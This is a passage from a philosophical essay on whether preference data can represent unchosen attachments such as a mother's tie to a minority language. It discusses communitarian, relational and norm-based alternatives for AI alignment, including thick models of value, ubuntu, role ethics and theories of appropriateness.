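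This case is in one way more useful than Maite's, because her fondness for her language makes her attachment easy to mistake for a strong liking. The young German probably isn't fond of his inheritance. Even if he comes to accept that it gives him obligations, he may wish it didn't, and a list of his wishes would show mainly that he would like to be rid of it.

MacIntyre allowed that people can rebel against the roles they inherit, but he saw rebellion as one way of expressing an inherited identity. That makes the claim about identity very hard to test. If a person expresses her membership in a village whether she stays loyal to it or flees it, nothing she does could count against her having a constitutive attachment. Utility functions have the same weakness when their outcomes are described in enough detail to fit any behaviour.

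Charles Taylor's idea of strong evaluation is easier to apply. In "What Is Human Agency?" (1977), he distinguished two ways of judging one's own desires. In weak evaluation, a person asks what she wants more, for instance whether to swim before or after lunch. In strong evaluation, she asks what her desires are worth, and uses words like "brave", "petty" or "disloyal". Suppose Maite nearly always switches to the majority language when strangers can hear her talking to her son. She does it to avoid their stares, and she thinks it cowardly. A model trained on her behaviour would give the switch a high score and learn nothing about her opinion of it.

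A preferentist can add a second-order preference, here Maite's wish that she minded the stares less. Taylor thought this was not enough. A man on a diet also wishes he had no appetite for cake, but he need not think the appetite unworthy of him. If he stops caring about his weight, he has changed his mind without making a mistake. It is hard to say what would make a taste for cake wrong, but strong evaluations can be wrong, so Maite may be deceiving herself if she persuades herself that the switch was never cowardly.

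Taylor used the same idea against Jean-Paul Sartre, who had described a young man in occupied France torn between staying with his mother and leaving to fight. Sartre held that no principle could settle the matter and that the young man had to choose. Taylor replied that if the young man's choice created the two claims on him, he could escape his dilemma by deciding that one of them didn't count. He is torn because both claims exist before he chooses. This is perhaps the best argument that some attachments are discovered rather than chosen, and it doesn't depend on any theory about what makes him the person he is.

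In a later essay, "Irreducibly Social Goods", Taylor turned from desires to the things people value. *Irreducibly Social Goods as a Presupposition for the Defense of Collective Right*, a commentary in Portuguese, explains his main distinction, between convergent and irreducibly social goods. Convergent goods can be broken down into goods for separate individuals. For example, a flood barrier protects each house behind it, and one could list what each owner gains. An irreducibly social good cannot be broken down this way, because it consists in something a group shares or has meaning only against a common background. Language is one example, and friendship is another, since it cannot be divided into parts that each friend has separately.

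According to Rothfork's course notes on the essay, *Notes, Questions & Answers & #7*, Taylor thought it confused to treat a language as only a means to things that individuals enjoy, as an economist might. We can describe dry houses without mentioning the barrier and then look for a cheaper way to keep them dry, but nobody can do the same for what is good about a joke or a prayer in Maite's language. Taylor concluded that if the experiences are worth having, the cultures that make them possible are worth fostering, "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves".

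His argument shows that one cannot specify the good without the language, but not that the language is good for anything beyond the people who joke and pray in it. The essay therefore undermines the idea that each person's share of every good can be written down separately, but it does not refute ethical individualism.

### The argument in steps

Applied to preference data, the communitarian argument runs roughly as follows.

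1. People have some attachments that they did not choose.
2. Some of these attachments are constitutive: they help make up the standpoint from which a person judges her options.
3. Such an attachment gives a person reasons that do not depend on how much she wants what they favour.
4. Preference data records which options a person ranks above others, and a model fitted to it can add at most how strongly or how consistently she does so.
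5. An AI system that is meant to respect an attachment in situations nobody has asked about needs to know what kind of reasons it gives.
6. Therefore preference data, however much of it a developer collects, is not enough for respecting such attachments, and the system must represent them in some other way.

The argument depends on premise 3. Without it, an attachment could be unchosen and central to Maite's life and still be just a very strong preference, which a large enough number could represent. The identity claim in premise 2 made the argument famous, but the argument reaches almost the same conclusion without it. For example, a man who has promised to visit his aunt has a reason to go even if he would rather stay at home, and the promise need not be part of his identity. Communitarians add that people can acquire reasons of this sort by being born in a particular place, without promising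 anything.

Premise 4 depends on what "preference" means. In the broad sense that decision theorists use, the man who visits his aunt shows by going that he prefers to keep his promise. The data therefore includes the result of his thinking, but not the fact that he would have thought he was obliged to go even if he had wanted to go less.

### What revising an attachment shows

Will Kymlicka argued in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* that Sandel asked liberals to defend more than they need to. Their position requires only that every end be open to re-examination, not that a self can step outside all its ends at once. Maite can question her loyalty to the language while taking for granted that she is a mother and a believer, and at another time she can question her faith while taking that loyalty for granted. In Kymlicka's terms, she compares one encumbered self with another, without having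 to imagine an unencumbered one.

Sandel had already conceded most of this. In the essay that Farrelly reprints, he writes that a person can gain some distance from her history by reflecting on it, but that the distance is "always precarious and provisional". If both sides accept that people can question any of their attachments but never all of them together, they seem to have little left to disagree about concerning the self. A monk who leaves his order after thirty years may say, perhaps accurately, that the loss made him a different man, but he was able to leave and he still exists to describe the change.

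In "Justice as Fairness: Political not Metaphysical" (1985), Rawls denied that the original position was a theory of what people are. He wrote that reasoning inside it no more commits someone to such a theory than playing Monopoly commits a player to believing that he is a landlord. Rawls accepted that people may find it unthinkable to view themselves apart from their faith or their loyalties. He claimed only that a woman who converts keeps her rights as a citizen. *Reassessing the Self* (2025) defends him similarly, arguing that Sandel confuses the hypothetical choosers of the original position with Rawls's actual account of moral personhood. *Liberal Defense of Rawls and Kymlicka Against the Communitarian Critique*, a thesis on the debate, describes Rawls's later strategy as separating public from private life, and calls his search for the moral foundations of liberalism "seemingly communitarian".

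A developer could borrow this defence and say that a reward model is a training device and isn't meant to describe Maite. That seems fair for rules that protect every user alike, such as a rule against helping anyone stalk her. However, Rawls designed his device for constitutions and other basic institutions, where ignoring people's attachments helps to treat them equally. An assistant that advises a mother about schools is dealing with her private life, where Rawls agreed that people may be unable to set their attachments aside. His reply therefore helps the developer least in the kind of conversation that people actually have with assistants.

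Even so, institutions that ignore attachments sometimes protect them best. Sandel's lecture discusses two American cases about saluting the flag. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the expulsion of two children of Jehovah's Witnesses who would not salute, because schools could legitimately cultivate a common loyalty. In 1943 the Court reversed itself and put such matters beyond the reach of officials. Sandel regards the later ruling as a step in the decline of the civic tradition. But the children had a binding tie to their faith, and the neutral ruling protected it. He might answer that neutrality protects faith while wrongly treating it as a choice. He quotes a Supreme Court justice who wrote in 1985 that the religious beliefs worthy of respect are those people have freely chosen. A believer who thinks she is obeying a command would not describe her faith that way, and a court that saw her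 observance as a choice might think it reasonable to ask her to choose differently.

Amy Gutmann's "Communitarian Critics of Liberalism" (1985) accused Sandel of offering a false choice between a self with no given ends and a self wholly made of them. Most people are somewhere in between. She also worried about what close communities do to dissenters, and remarked that the critics wanted to live in Salem without believing in witches. Dagger's *The Sandelian Republic and the Encumbered Self* (1999) raises the related worry that Sandel's appeal to obligations of membership threatens liberal principles on which he himself relies. An assistant that had learned that speakers owe loyalty to Maite's language might create this danger by pressing that duty on the man from her village who dropped the language at eighteen and never missed it. The claim that attachments give reasons independent of desire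 is therefore safest when it concerns the reasons a person recognises on reflection, because it then does not entitle anyone else to tell her what she owes.

With that limit, the claim withstands the liberal replies better than the claim about identity does. People can revise their beliefs too, but nobody concludes from this that beliefs are preferences. An engineer who thinks a bridge is safe should change her mind if she finds a crack, but she can't change it just because she wants to. Maite may be in a similar position. She could come to think that she owes the language nothing, perhaps after learning that the elders invented half of its supposed traditions. But she would need a reason of that sort, and being tired of the long drive to the small school would not be one.

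Kymlicka's case for revisability also supports this view. He valued the freedom to re-examine our ends because we have an interest in leading a life that really is good, and we may be mistaken about what that life is. This assumes, as Taylor also thought, that there is something to be mistaken about. Rawls, too, refused to measure people's claims by the intensity of their desires. In *The Limits of Liberalism*, Honneth (1995) sides with the liberals up to a point where he thinks the communitarians have a better, though still unclear, argument. Liberals and communitarians were closer on desire and worth than their polemics suggest, and neither side gives much support to representing a person by the strength of her preferences.

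Whether an attachment counts as a taste can matter in practice. In a passage that Kymlicka quotes in Farrelly's reader, Rawls argues that people with expensive tastes have no claim to extra resources, because they can adjust their likes and dislikes to what they can reasonably expect. On this view, someone who prefers champagne to beer should not get a larger income. If Maite's attachment is a taste, the same reasoning suggests that she should pay for the small school herself or learn to like the large one. If it is an obligation, changing what she wants would not remove it, although the public might still decide that it can't afford the school.

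The difference also matters in practice when people's wants change, even if their earlier choices were identical. Suppose an assistant praises the large school so persistently that, after a year, Maite no longer cares about the language. If she had only liked it, however strongly, she has lost one pleasure and might find others. If she had thought she owed something to her neighbours and her grandmother's generation, the assistant has led her to neglect an obligation, and her being content now doesn't settle whether that was all right.

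A preferentist can reply that the assistant should go by the preferences Maite had at the start, which probably included a wish not to be talked out of them. This works, but somebody has to decide that her earlier preferences take priority over her later ones. A smoker who is talked out of smoking is usually better off, so the rule cannot be that earlier preferences always take priority. The developer could also ask Maite directly whether she would mind ceasing to care, and her answer would be very informative preference data. So the conclusion of the numbered argument is too strong if it means that no question about preferences could reveal the difference. It is more defensible to say that a developer has to know about the difference before he can ask, and then has to store the answer as something other than a higher score.

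### Thick models of value

The argument entered AI alignment in roughly this weaker form. In December 2025, about thirty researchers, including Gabriel, published the position paper *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). They want to align AI systems and the institutions around them together, and they think both rely on a poor description of what people value. For example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for a recommender system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for its investors. They call the usual description "preferentist modeling of value", which represents what people value as preferences that must satisfy only formal conditions such as transitivity, and leaves out where those preferences came from, what justifies them and what they mean socially.

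One objection Edelman and colleagues raise is that preferences inferred from behaviour mix values with everything else that affects behaviour. A man who puts his career ahead of his family looks the same in the data whether he is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Economists have tried to remove these other influences, for example by leaving out choices made under addiction or by asking what people would want with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone must first decide what counts as addiction or full information, and that preferences cannot settle this. Asking better questions has the same problem, they say. To learn whether someone values integrity, a developer must already know to ask about telling the truth when it is unkind.

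They also object that preferences contain no reasons, which is Taylor's complaint about strength and worth applied to groups. A ranking can show that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, but not that the first thinks free speech helps people find the truth or that the second worries about human dignity. A disagreement that people could argue about then looks like a difference in taste.

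The objection closest to Sandel is that preferences "reduce social meanings to private utilities". For example, clapping in a concert hall expresses appreciation because of a shared convention. A preference model can record that people clap and explain it by assigning them a small reward for following the norm or some later benefit from being polite. Edelman and colleagues think both explanations miss what the audience is doing.

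They concede, however, that preference models can "technically model social phenomena" with other-regarding preferences, norm-dependent strategies or role-based utility functions. They claim that these devices don't capture social life natively and that some social decisions may not fit individual optimisation at all. For most cases, the dispute is therefore about convenience and reliability. This is a weaker objection than saying that preference models misdescribe the self, but engineers have good reason to take it seriously. One could in principle write Maite's sense of obligation into a very large table of ranked outcomes, but nobody would, and a developer who read the table would struggle to find the obligation in it.

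The obvious alternative is to write values down in plain language, as AI companies already do in the lists of principles they train their models on. Edelman and colleagues think unstructured text has its own defects. A system told to be helpful may give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse to help, or explain the ideas without giving answers, and the word "helpful" doesn't determine which it should do. Text can also contain slogans, which may express a considered value or only show which political side the writer is on.

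They propose instead thick models of value, which are representations built on some view of what a value or a norm is, but which leave open which ones people should hold. They compare this to a grammar, which restricts how sentences are built without dictating what anyone says. One model might count something as a value only if it is part of living well and not merely a means to something else. Another might count something as a norm only if a real community practises and accepts it. Others test whether a value stays useful from many standpoints, or whether adopting it would correct an error in an earlier one. Their main working example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which uses chatbot interviews to find out what people attend to when they make hard choices.

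For Maite, a thick model might record that she wants small classes to help her son progress, that she values for its own sake his being able to talk to his grandmother, and that she and her neighbours accept a norm against letting the school close. If the school changed its teaching language, a system could use this record to identify which of her reasons still applied. This does not require Sandel's theory of the self. Thick models respond to the claim that attachments give a particular kind of reason, and a developer who agrees with Kymlicka about revisability could consistently use them.

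Edelman and colleagues want models that separate people's values from social pressure, but for someone with an inherited attachment, like Maite, the two have the same source. Her parents and neighbours taught her to love the language, and they would also disapprove if she gave it up. Filtering out too much outside influence would remove her attachment as well, while filtering out none would count the neighbours' disapproval as one of her values. Edelman and colleagues suggest asking what people would endorse after reflection. This helps, but the problem of social influence returns because what she endorses may depend on whom she reflects with.

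The other difficulty is that asking people to justify their values will favour those who are good at it. Kymlicka warned in the 1980s that a state which ranked ways of life through public debate would create "a dictatorship of the articulate". He argued that minorities would have to defend their practices in terms the majority already accepted, and might misdescribe them in doing so. Maite's neighbour may be unable to say why the language matters. Or she may tell an interviewer that bilingual children do better in exams, because she has learned that outsiders listen to that argument. The interviewer would then record a reason that isn't hers. Choosing between two schools at least doesn't require her to be eloquent.

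It is too early to say how serious these difficulties are. Edelman and colleagues write that early research shows thick models are viable, but in their table comparing the three approaches they describe thick models as "Still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Their criticism of preferences draws on decades of philosophy and economics and is better supported than their alternative. The paper does not show that a thick model would treat a member of a small community better than a preference model whose designer had asked good questions.

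### Communities that decide for themselves

Thick models change how a system describes Maite's values but leave the developer in charge of the system. Brian Boyd's 2024 New Atlantis essay, *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, starts from the communities instead. "Amistics" means a culture's choices about which technologies to adopt. The word comes from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves* and refers to the Amish, who weigh each new device, from roller skates to power tools, against their rule of life. Their settlements don't all reach the same answer. Boyd thinks every culture makes such choices, mostly without noticing.

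He complains that the "we" in much writing on AI ethics is either all of humanity or the victims of some injustice. He argues that neither group can decide how a household or a school should use AI, because people settle such matters with their friends, congregations and school boards. He gives the example of parents who want to keep phones away from their children, which is much easier if the other children in the class don't have phones either. A preferentist could describe this as a preference that depends on what other families do. But if a developer asks a parent alone, taking the other families' behaviour as given, she might well say that her child should have a phone.

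Boyd relies on a passage from MacIntyre's *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), which holds that power belongs to those who decide what the alternatives are. Voters and consumers express preferences among the options in front of them, while an elite controls which options are offered and how they are presented. This applies closely to preference data. An annotator comparing two replies about schools can prefer either one, but because every option is a reply from the assistant, she usually cannot answer that the village should discuss the matter at its next meeting and that no assistant should be advising on it.

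In an essay in The New Atlantis, Boyd tests the point on a chatbot built with Moral Graph Elicitation, a method he otherwise admires. A father tells it that his son is bored at school and doesn't want to take his prescribed Ritalin. The chatbot asks sensible questions and suggests seeing the doctor about a change. Boyd says he might tell another father in that position that the boy was right and should leave the school. He doubts that a large company would let its product give that advice, given the criticism it would attract. One invented piece of advice proves little about what current systems would recommend, but the commercial pressure he describes is plausible, and it would affect a system with a thick model of the father's values as much as any other.

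Boyd proposes that researchers build several systems, each drawing on a single coherent tradition such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism, instead of one wise system for everybody. He says a chatbot should decline some moral questions until it knows which tradition the user wants it to answer from. This takes MacIntyre seriously, because it lets a tradition supply the alternatives as well as the choice among them. Boyd reports no test of the idea, and he admits that in many places the "we" is not coherent enough to decide anything. Even where it is, people often belong to more than one tradition. Maite may be a speaker of her language, a Catholic and a trade unionist, and when she asks about the school she may be trying to work out which of these should count most. An assistant that required her to name her tradition before it answered would be asking her to settle that question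 first.

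## The case for learning relationships, roles and norms

Boyd would have assistants learn from whole traditions, but Maite might say that her ties are to her mother, her son and the families on her street, and that she has never thought much about a tradition. Relational philosophers would agree with her, because they see the tie between particular people as the basic unit of moral life. They think an assistant ought to understand her relationships one by one. Norm-first theorists focus on the rules that people enforce on one another through approval and blame, and they regard preferences as largely a product of those rules. Both groups want to change what a system learns and how it combines the answers, but they differ a good deal in how much guidance they give developers.

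### A person through other persons

Ubuntu is a southern African ethical outlook, often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. People use the saying to mean both that we become who we are through others and that we become more fully persons by living well with them. In 2007 the philosopher Thaddeus Metz turned this into a principle that an act is right, roughly, so far as it produces harmony and reduces discord. For him, people are in harmony when they identify with each other, thinking of themselves as a "we" with shared projects, and show solidarity by helping each other for the other's sake. A neighbour who scolds Maite for speaking the majority language but never offers to mind her son identifies with her without showing much solidarity. A foreign donor who pays for the school's new roof shows solidarity without identifying much with the people who use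 it.

Metz applied these ideas to machines in a 2021 essay against programming AI to maximise utility. One of his reasons is that people owe more to their families than to strangers, whereas utilitarianism weighs everyone's interests equally. A preferentist can give Maite's relatives a large weight in her utility function. But Metz, like the communitarians, is concerned with what she owes them, which may stay the same through years when she can hardly bear to visit.

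Sabelo Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) uses ubuntu to make a broader political argument. He thinks that AI inherited a Western view in which rationality makes someone a person, and that this view obscures how much people depend on one another. His conclusions are mostly about governance, for instance that communities should help design the automated systems whose decisions affect them. Neither he nor Metz specifies what a training set should contain.

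The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane comes closer to giving developers instructions. In *Algorithmic Injustice* (2021), she draws on ubuntu and Black feminist thought, among other sources, and asks designers to begin with the people a system is most likely to harm, treat every definition of fairness as open to revision, and put understanding before prediction. Putting understanding first would change how developers judge a reward model, since they usually test it by how often it predicts choices outside its training data. A model that predicted Maite's choices nine times in ten would still fall short of Birhane's standard if nobody involved could explain why her language was in trouble. However, Birhane sets priorities for a project without specifying a training method.

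### Roles, dharma and care

Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont's Confucian role ethics describes ties between people as roles, such as parent, child, neighbour and teacher. Rosemont held that a person is the sum of her roles and does not merely play them. This goes further than Sandel, who allowed that people can gain some distance from their history. On Rosemont's view, if we took away Maite's roles as mother, daughter and neighbour, nobody would be left to choose. The roles also guide her, because calling someone a mother implies a standard for being a good one.

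Confucians traditionally learn such standards from admired people more than from rules. A dataset in that spirit might collect accounts of how parents whom Maite's neighbours respect handled hard choices. Research on Confucian machines has mostly dealt with the narrower question of how they should talk. The roboticist Tom Williams, the ethicist Qin Zhu and colleagues have explored robots that object to a wrongful request by appealing to a relationship, such as what a good friend would do, instead of citing a rule. Such a robot still needs to learn from some source what a good friend would do.

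In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2023) borrows the concept of viśeṣa-dharma from Hindu thought. Dharma means right conduct, and viśeṣa-dharma is the part that depends on particulars, rather than the duties everyone shares. Traditionally it included the duties of a person's social station and stage of life. Varshney uses the term more broadly, for notions of right and wrong that vary with context. He uses it to argue against "moral absolutism", by which he means a model provider treating its own (usually Western) ethics as correct for everybody. He asks for models that outsiders can modify, a process open to the wider society, and attention to kinds of knowledge that colonial powers pushed aside, which may be in music or ceremony as well as text.

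Varshney's example of a step in this direction is UlizaLlama. Jacaranda Health trained Meta's open model Llama 2 further on 322 million tokens (word fragments) of Kiswahili, then tuned it to answer questions about health and farming in East Africa. Speakers of Maite's language could try the same if they had enough text. Varshney also describes low-rank adaptation, which needs less computation because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains only a small set of numbers to add to its weights. A community could own such an add-on without owning the model. His proposal is the most practical in this group, but it adapts a model to a community or an application, and would not by itself give an assistant any information about Maite and her mother.

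Care ethics focuses on particular relationships. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents a programme by Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and the researcher Caroline Green. They adapt the political theorist Joan Tronto's account of care, in which a person notices a need, takes responsibility for it, acts competently, and then finds out how the other person received the help. They add solidarity within a community and a principle they call symbiosis, meaning that communities create AI for themselves and that the AI stops when it has done enough. They compare such a system to a kami, a Shinto spirit that looks after one patch of land.

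Tang and Green call the programme an invitation to collaborate rather than a finished framework, and present it as a complement to existing safety methods. It contains no training procedure, but Tronto's last step, care-receiving, suggests a kind of data that developers seldom collect. An annotator marks the better reply a minute after reading it. If developers took care-receiving seriously, they would go back to the family a year later and ask how the boy was getting on at school and whether his grandmother still understood him.

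### What Maite cannot tell the assistant

To advise Maite in a relational way, an assistant would have to learn about her ties to her son, her mother and her neighbours, and Maite could not supply all of this information herself. She may believe that her mother would be heartbroken if the boy grew up without the language, while her mother, who gets by well enough in the majority language, may worry more that he has no friends. The assistant would find this out only by hearing from her mother. But her mother never asked to use the assistant and may not want it to keep notes on her, so the method raises a problem of consent that ordinary comparisons avoid.

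A preferentist would welcome most of this as better information. Maite wants to do right by her mother, and now she knows what her mother thinks. The two views lead to different advice only in rarer cases. Suppose Maite and her sister drift apart over ten years, one in the village and the other in the capital, and neither minds. They both have what they want, but on Metz's principle they have still lost something, because there is less harmony between them. An assistant built on that principle would have a reason to suggest a phone call. Many people would welcome the suggestion once but would switch the assistant off if it came every week. Relational value of this sort seems real enough for an assistant to mention, but it's a poor reason for the assistant to steer people.

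### Preferences as the product of norms

Norm-first theorists have done more to explain how people come to want things. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. A sanction is anything said or done that conveys approval or disapproval, such as a raised eyebrow. A behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, shared across much of society, encourages it or discourages the alternative. Some norms are explicit, like laws and proverbs, but people also follow implicit ones, like how close to stand to a stranger, without being able to state them.

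Leibo and his colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, model a person as if she made decisions by answering three questions. What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? She answers by drawing on memory and predicting what comes next, much as a language model continues a text. The model has no number for reward or utility. The researchers offer it as a useful way of talking about people and don't claim that it describes what people really are.

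On this account, Maite's attachment to the language begins with behaviour. She remembers hundreds of evenings of talking and singing in it, concludes that she is the kind of person who belongs to it, and chooses the school such a person would choose. Leibo and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone answers "what kind of person am I?" with the belief that her group's folk culture is worth fighting to preserve. They also quote the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and that the reverse is seldom true.

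Even if conventions and institutions produce preferences, it takes more argument to show that a developer can't treat preferences as the fixed starting point. A shoemaker can take Maite's shoe size as given, even though it has causes too.

Unlike a shoemaker, who doesn't alter his customers' feet, an assistant that millions of people consult becomes part of the environment in which they form preferences, so it helps to create the preferences it is meant to serve. Social media gives some reason to worry about this. Leibo and colleagues cite a study by Brady and others, which found that users of a social network who received more likes and reposts for posts that praised or condemned others wrote more such posts in the following days. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a feedback system can change how people enforce norms as well as record what they like.

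The other difference is that one person may have several sets of preferences. Leibo and colleagues imagine a man who belongs to both a group that forbids alcohol and a whisky club. The group has no opinion on which Scotch is best, and the club prefers the smoky ones. They see no way to put these influences on one scale without knowing the context, and in practice he follows the group in some places and the club in others. They also describe a traveller whose health-conscious side prefers a beach to mountains, whose adventurous side prefers mountains to a foreign city, and whose intellectual side prefers the city to the beach. Her choices form a cycle, and each depends on which side of her the question brings out. If Maite is like this, her choice between two replies about schools partly reflects whether the wording made her think as a mother or as a speaker of the language.

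Leibo and colleagues accept that none of this refutes the theory that people maximise utility. They think both approaches can account for the facts, but that theirs is simpler because it doesn't have to assume a reward function. Defenders of the utility theory can reply with models in which preferences change slowly while behaviour changes fast. The argument therefore gives developers a good reason to watch how preferences arise, but a weaker reason to stop using preferences.

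Leibo and colleagues even give one argument for preference data. People usually pass on a norm by naming the favoured option ("this is how we do it here") without saying how the other options rank. Suppose half of Maite's neighbours put the small school first and half the large one, but all of them have the same compromise as their second choice, the large school with Saturday classes in the language. Someone who learned only from what people recommend would find out that the neighbours disagree, but not that this compromise exists. A questionnaire that had neighbours compare the options in pairs would reveal it.

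### Living together without agreeing

Leibo and colleagues also object to the idea that humanity has a hidden common goal which an AI system could discover, and they single out Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as its purest version. In their view, disagreements about values are too deep for more knowledge or better reasoning to resolve. Societies hold together anyway because courts, manners, elections and other practices settle conflicts or keep them small. They argue that a shared AI system will always please some groups more than others, so its designers should worry about keeping the less satisfied groups engaged in society. They would rather see many systems that communities of users customise than a single one that talks to everybody like a customer-service representative.

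*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), a sequel by several of the same researchers, compares society to a patchwork quilt. It also addresses the charge of relativism. The patches may follow any pattern, but a quilt falls apart without sound stitching, and researchers can rigorously study which ways of learning norms and settling disputes hold a society together. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to rationality, so that what counts as a good argument is also a matter of norms.

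In Maite's case, an assistant built on this theory would first ask what people in her position usually do and what others say about them when they don't. It would learn this more from the community's talk, praise and gossip than from her. But under the theory, what is appropriate between friends or relatives, unlike between strangers, depends on their own history. Two friends may take turns paying for dinner, for example. If Maite once promised her mother that the boy would learn the language, the assistant couldn't discover that by surveying the village. So a norm-first assistant would still need some of the knowledge that relational philosophers ask for.

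Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, puts institutions at the centre. She argues in *Alignment is social*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, that human societies have always had to get self-interested people to behave in ways that are good for others. In her account, societies do this by classifying behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, through informal custom and formal bodies such as courts, rather than by giving everyone the same preferences or averaging the ones they have. People then adjust their behaviour to fit the classification.

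A classification can differ from any average of preferences. Most parents in Maite's village might prefer the large school for their own children, and each might like to leave quietly, yet they might agree that a family that leaves without warning the others has behaved badly. An assistant trained on what each parent wants would help Maite leave without telling anyone. An assistant that followed the classification would tell her to speak to the other families first. It could learn the classification from school meetings and from whom people blamed the last time somebody left.

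Hadfield proposes building AI agents with normative competence, the ability to work out and follow a community's classifications. She would also use reinforcement learning to train models to justify their behaviour in ways that hold up in debate, and would set up real juries of citizens to oversee what models do. Such a jury could hear a dispute over advice about the school and rule on it. Developers would then have a verdict that people had argued over, instead of a count of clicks made in private.

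An experiment published in 2022 by Raphael Köster, Hadfield, Leibo and others suggests that outsiders should be slow to dismiss norms that look pointless. In their simulation, agents foraged for berries, including a poisonous kind whose effects were delayed. The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berries better when eating them was taboo and other agents punished those who did. Adding a second taboo, against a harmless berry, improved the results further because it gave the agents more practice at enforcing rules. The custom in Maite's village of greeting the teacher in the old language might likewise help to maintain norms that matter more. However, these were simple simulated agents, and the experiment does not show that any particular human custom is useful.

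### The role of the assistant

Maite has roles as a mother, daughter and neighbour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) considers the role of the AI system itself. Its first author, Tan Zhi-Xuan, also worked on the thick models of value described earlier. The paper argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence about those things but a bad target.

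Tan and colleagues accept that some preferences depend on other people. This social influence can be merely instrumental, as when someone follows a custom because it is convenient, or constitutive, as in a parent's concern for her child. They consider formulas like Russell's, which include a term for other people, only a partial solution, because such formulas cannot distinguish a mother's love from a habit of obedience that her circumstances forced on her. Like Edelman and colleagues, they conclude that telling these influences apart requires a standard that isn't itself a preference.

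They suggest aligning each system with the standards appropriate to its job, and argue that developers already do this without noticing. An annotator who judges how well a reply follows instructions is assessing whether it is a good example of its kind, and may not be reporting what she wants. A reward model fitted to her answers therefore learns something about what makes a good assistant. This account fits InstructGPT's annotation instructions better than Community Alignment's, which called for purely personal preferences.

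Tan and colleagues sketch what a good general-purpose assistant would do. It would stay uncertain about what a person values and be slow to apply her preferences from one situation to another. When she faced a hard choice, it would help her understand the options without pretending to know which was best. It would let her values change through reflection or experience without manipulating them, and it would respect other people's interests too, even if that meant refusing a request.

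In Maite's case, the assistant learns what she cares about by talking with her, and learns how to advise parents from an agreement among the people its advice affects, who would include teachers, majority-language families and her neighbours. They might agree that the assistant should always mention what a choice would mean for a school at risk of closing, but never press a parent to save it. By following such a rule, the assistant would respect Maite's attachment without first having to measure it.

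Tan and colleagues want such standards to be ones that no affected person could reasonably reject, an idea they take from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. They admit that people may not agree, in which case they suggest that developers could use the standards people would agree to if they bargained. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, each group could run its own. For the remaining cases, they hope people will at least negotiate minimum protections. They add that agreeing on norms is easier than agreeing on how to weigh everyone's preferences.

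This last claim is plausible, since the village could agree on a rule for the assistant while disagreeing completely about schools. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is less reassuring, because somebody has to guess what the parties would have accepted. That person has much the same power as a designer who extrapolates people's volition.

### When the norms are unjust

Norms can be cruel, and a system that learned them accurately could spread that cruelty efficiently. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriate does not mean good, since people once considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research by Linda Babcock and others, which found that women volunteer for thankless tasks at work more often than men, receive more requests to do them, and accept more of those requests. If everyone in Maite's village expected mothers, but not fathers, to give up paid work so that children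 hear the language at home, an assistant that had learned this norm would tell Maite to resign.

One reply is that norms change, sometimes fast. Leibo and colleagues describe how a norm can collapse when many people secretly dislike it and then discover that speaking up has become safe. But an assistant might delay that discovery. It learns from the blame people express, so it misses their private doubts. It then repeats the norm to everyone who asks, which makes the norm seem more widely supported than it is. An assistant that reported the norm as a fact ("many of your neighbours would disapprove") without endorsing it would probably still do some harm, but less.

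The quilt comparison doesn't help much with this objection. If good stitching means keeping conflict under control, an oppressive order that keeps everyone quiet may count as well stitched. The demand to keep the losers engaged is better, but it protects people mainly when they are able to make trouble. Tan and colleagues have the strongest answer, because a mother could reasonably reject a rule that requires her to give up a career and her husband to give up nothing. But their answer depends on judging existing norms by a moral test, so tracking norms is no longer enough.

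Relational views face the same difficulty and have similar ways to answer it. An appeal to harmony can silence people who complain, but harmony as Metz defines it requires solidarity, which neighbours who exploit Maite's labour do not show her. In Confucian texts, a son should remonstrate with a father who does wrong. Duties of station in Hindu tradition were tied to caste, so Varshney has good reason to prefer the wider sense of viśeṣa-dharma and to stress that people within the tradition have always argued about it. Feminist philosophers have thought hardest about when a woman can have an inherited tie and still be free, and their accounts matter most once a member openly disagrees with her group.

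### When roles pull apart

In the *Analects*, a governor boasts to Confucius of a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that among his people, fathers cover for their sons and sons for their fathers, and that uprightness lies in doing so. The man's duties as a son conflict with his duties as a subject of the law, and Confucius puts family first. This ranking would help Maite if the conflict were only between her son and the neighbours, but not if the boy were unhappy at the small school and his grandmother wanted him to stay there, since both are family.

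Leibo and colleagues expect the context to determine which identity guides a person. Often it does, as with the man in the whisky club. But Maite chooses a school as a mother, a daughter and a neighbour all at once, and the situation doesn't determine which of these she should put first.

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that such conflicts block the proposal to align AI with role norms. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one option. If the two schools were exactly equal for Maite, a slightly better exam record at the large school would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference after the improvement, the schools were not equal. Role norms, like preferences, can produce such cases. A good adviser should care about both the boy's prospects and the family's ties, and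 no role description specifies how much of one to give up for the other.

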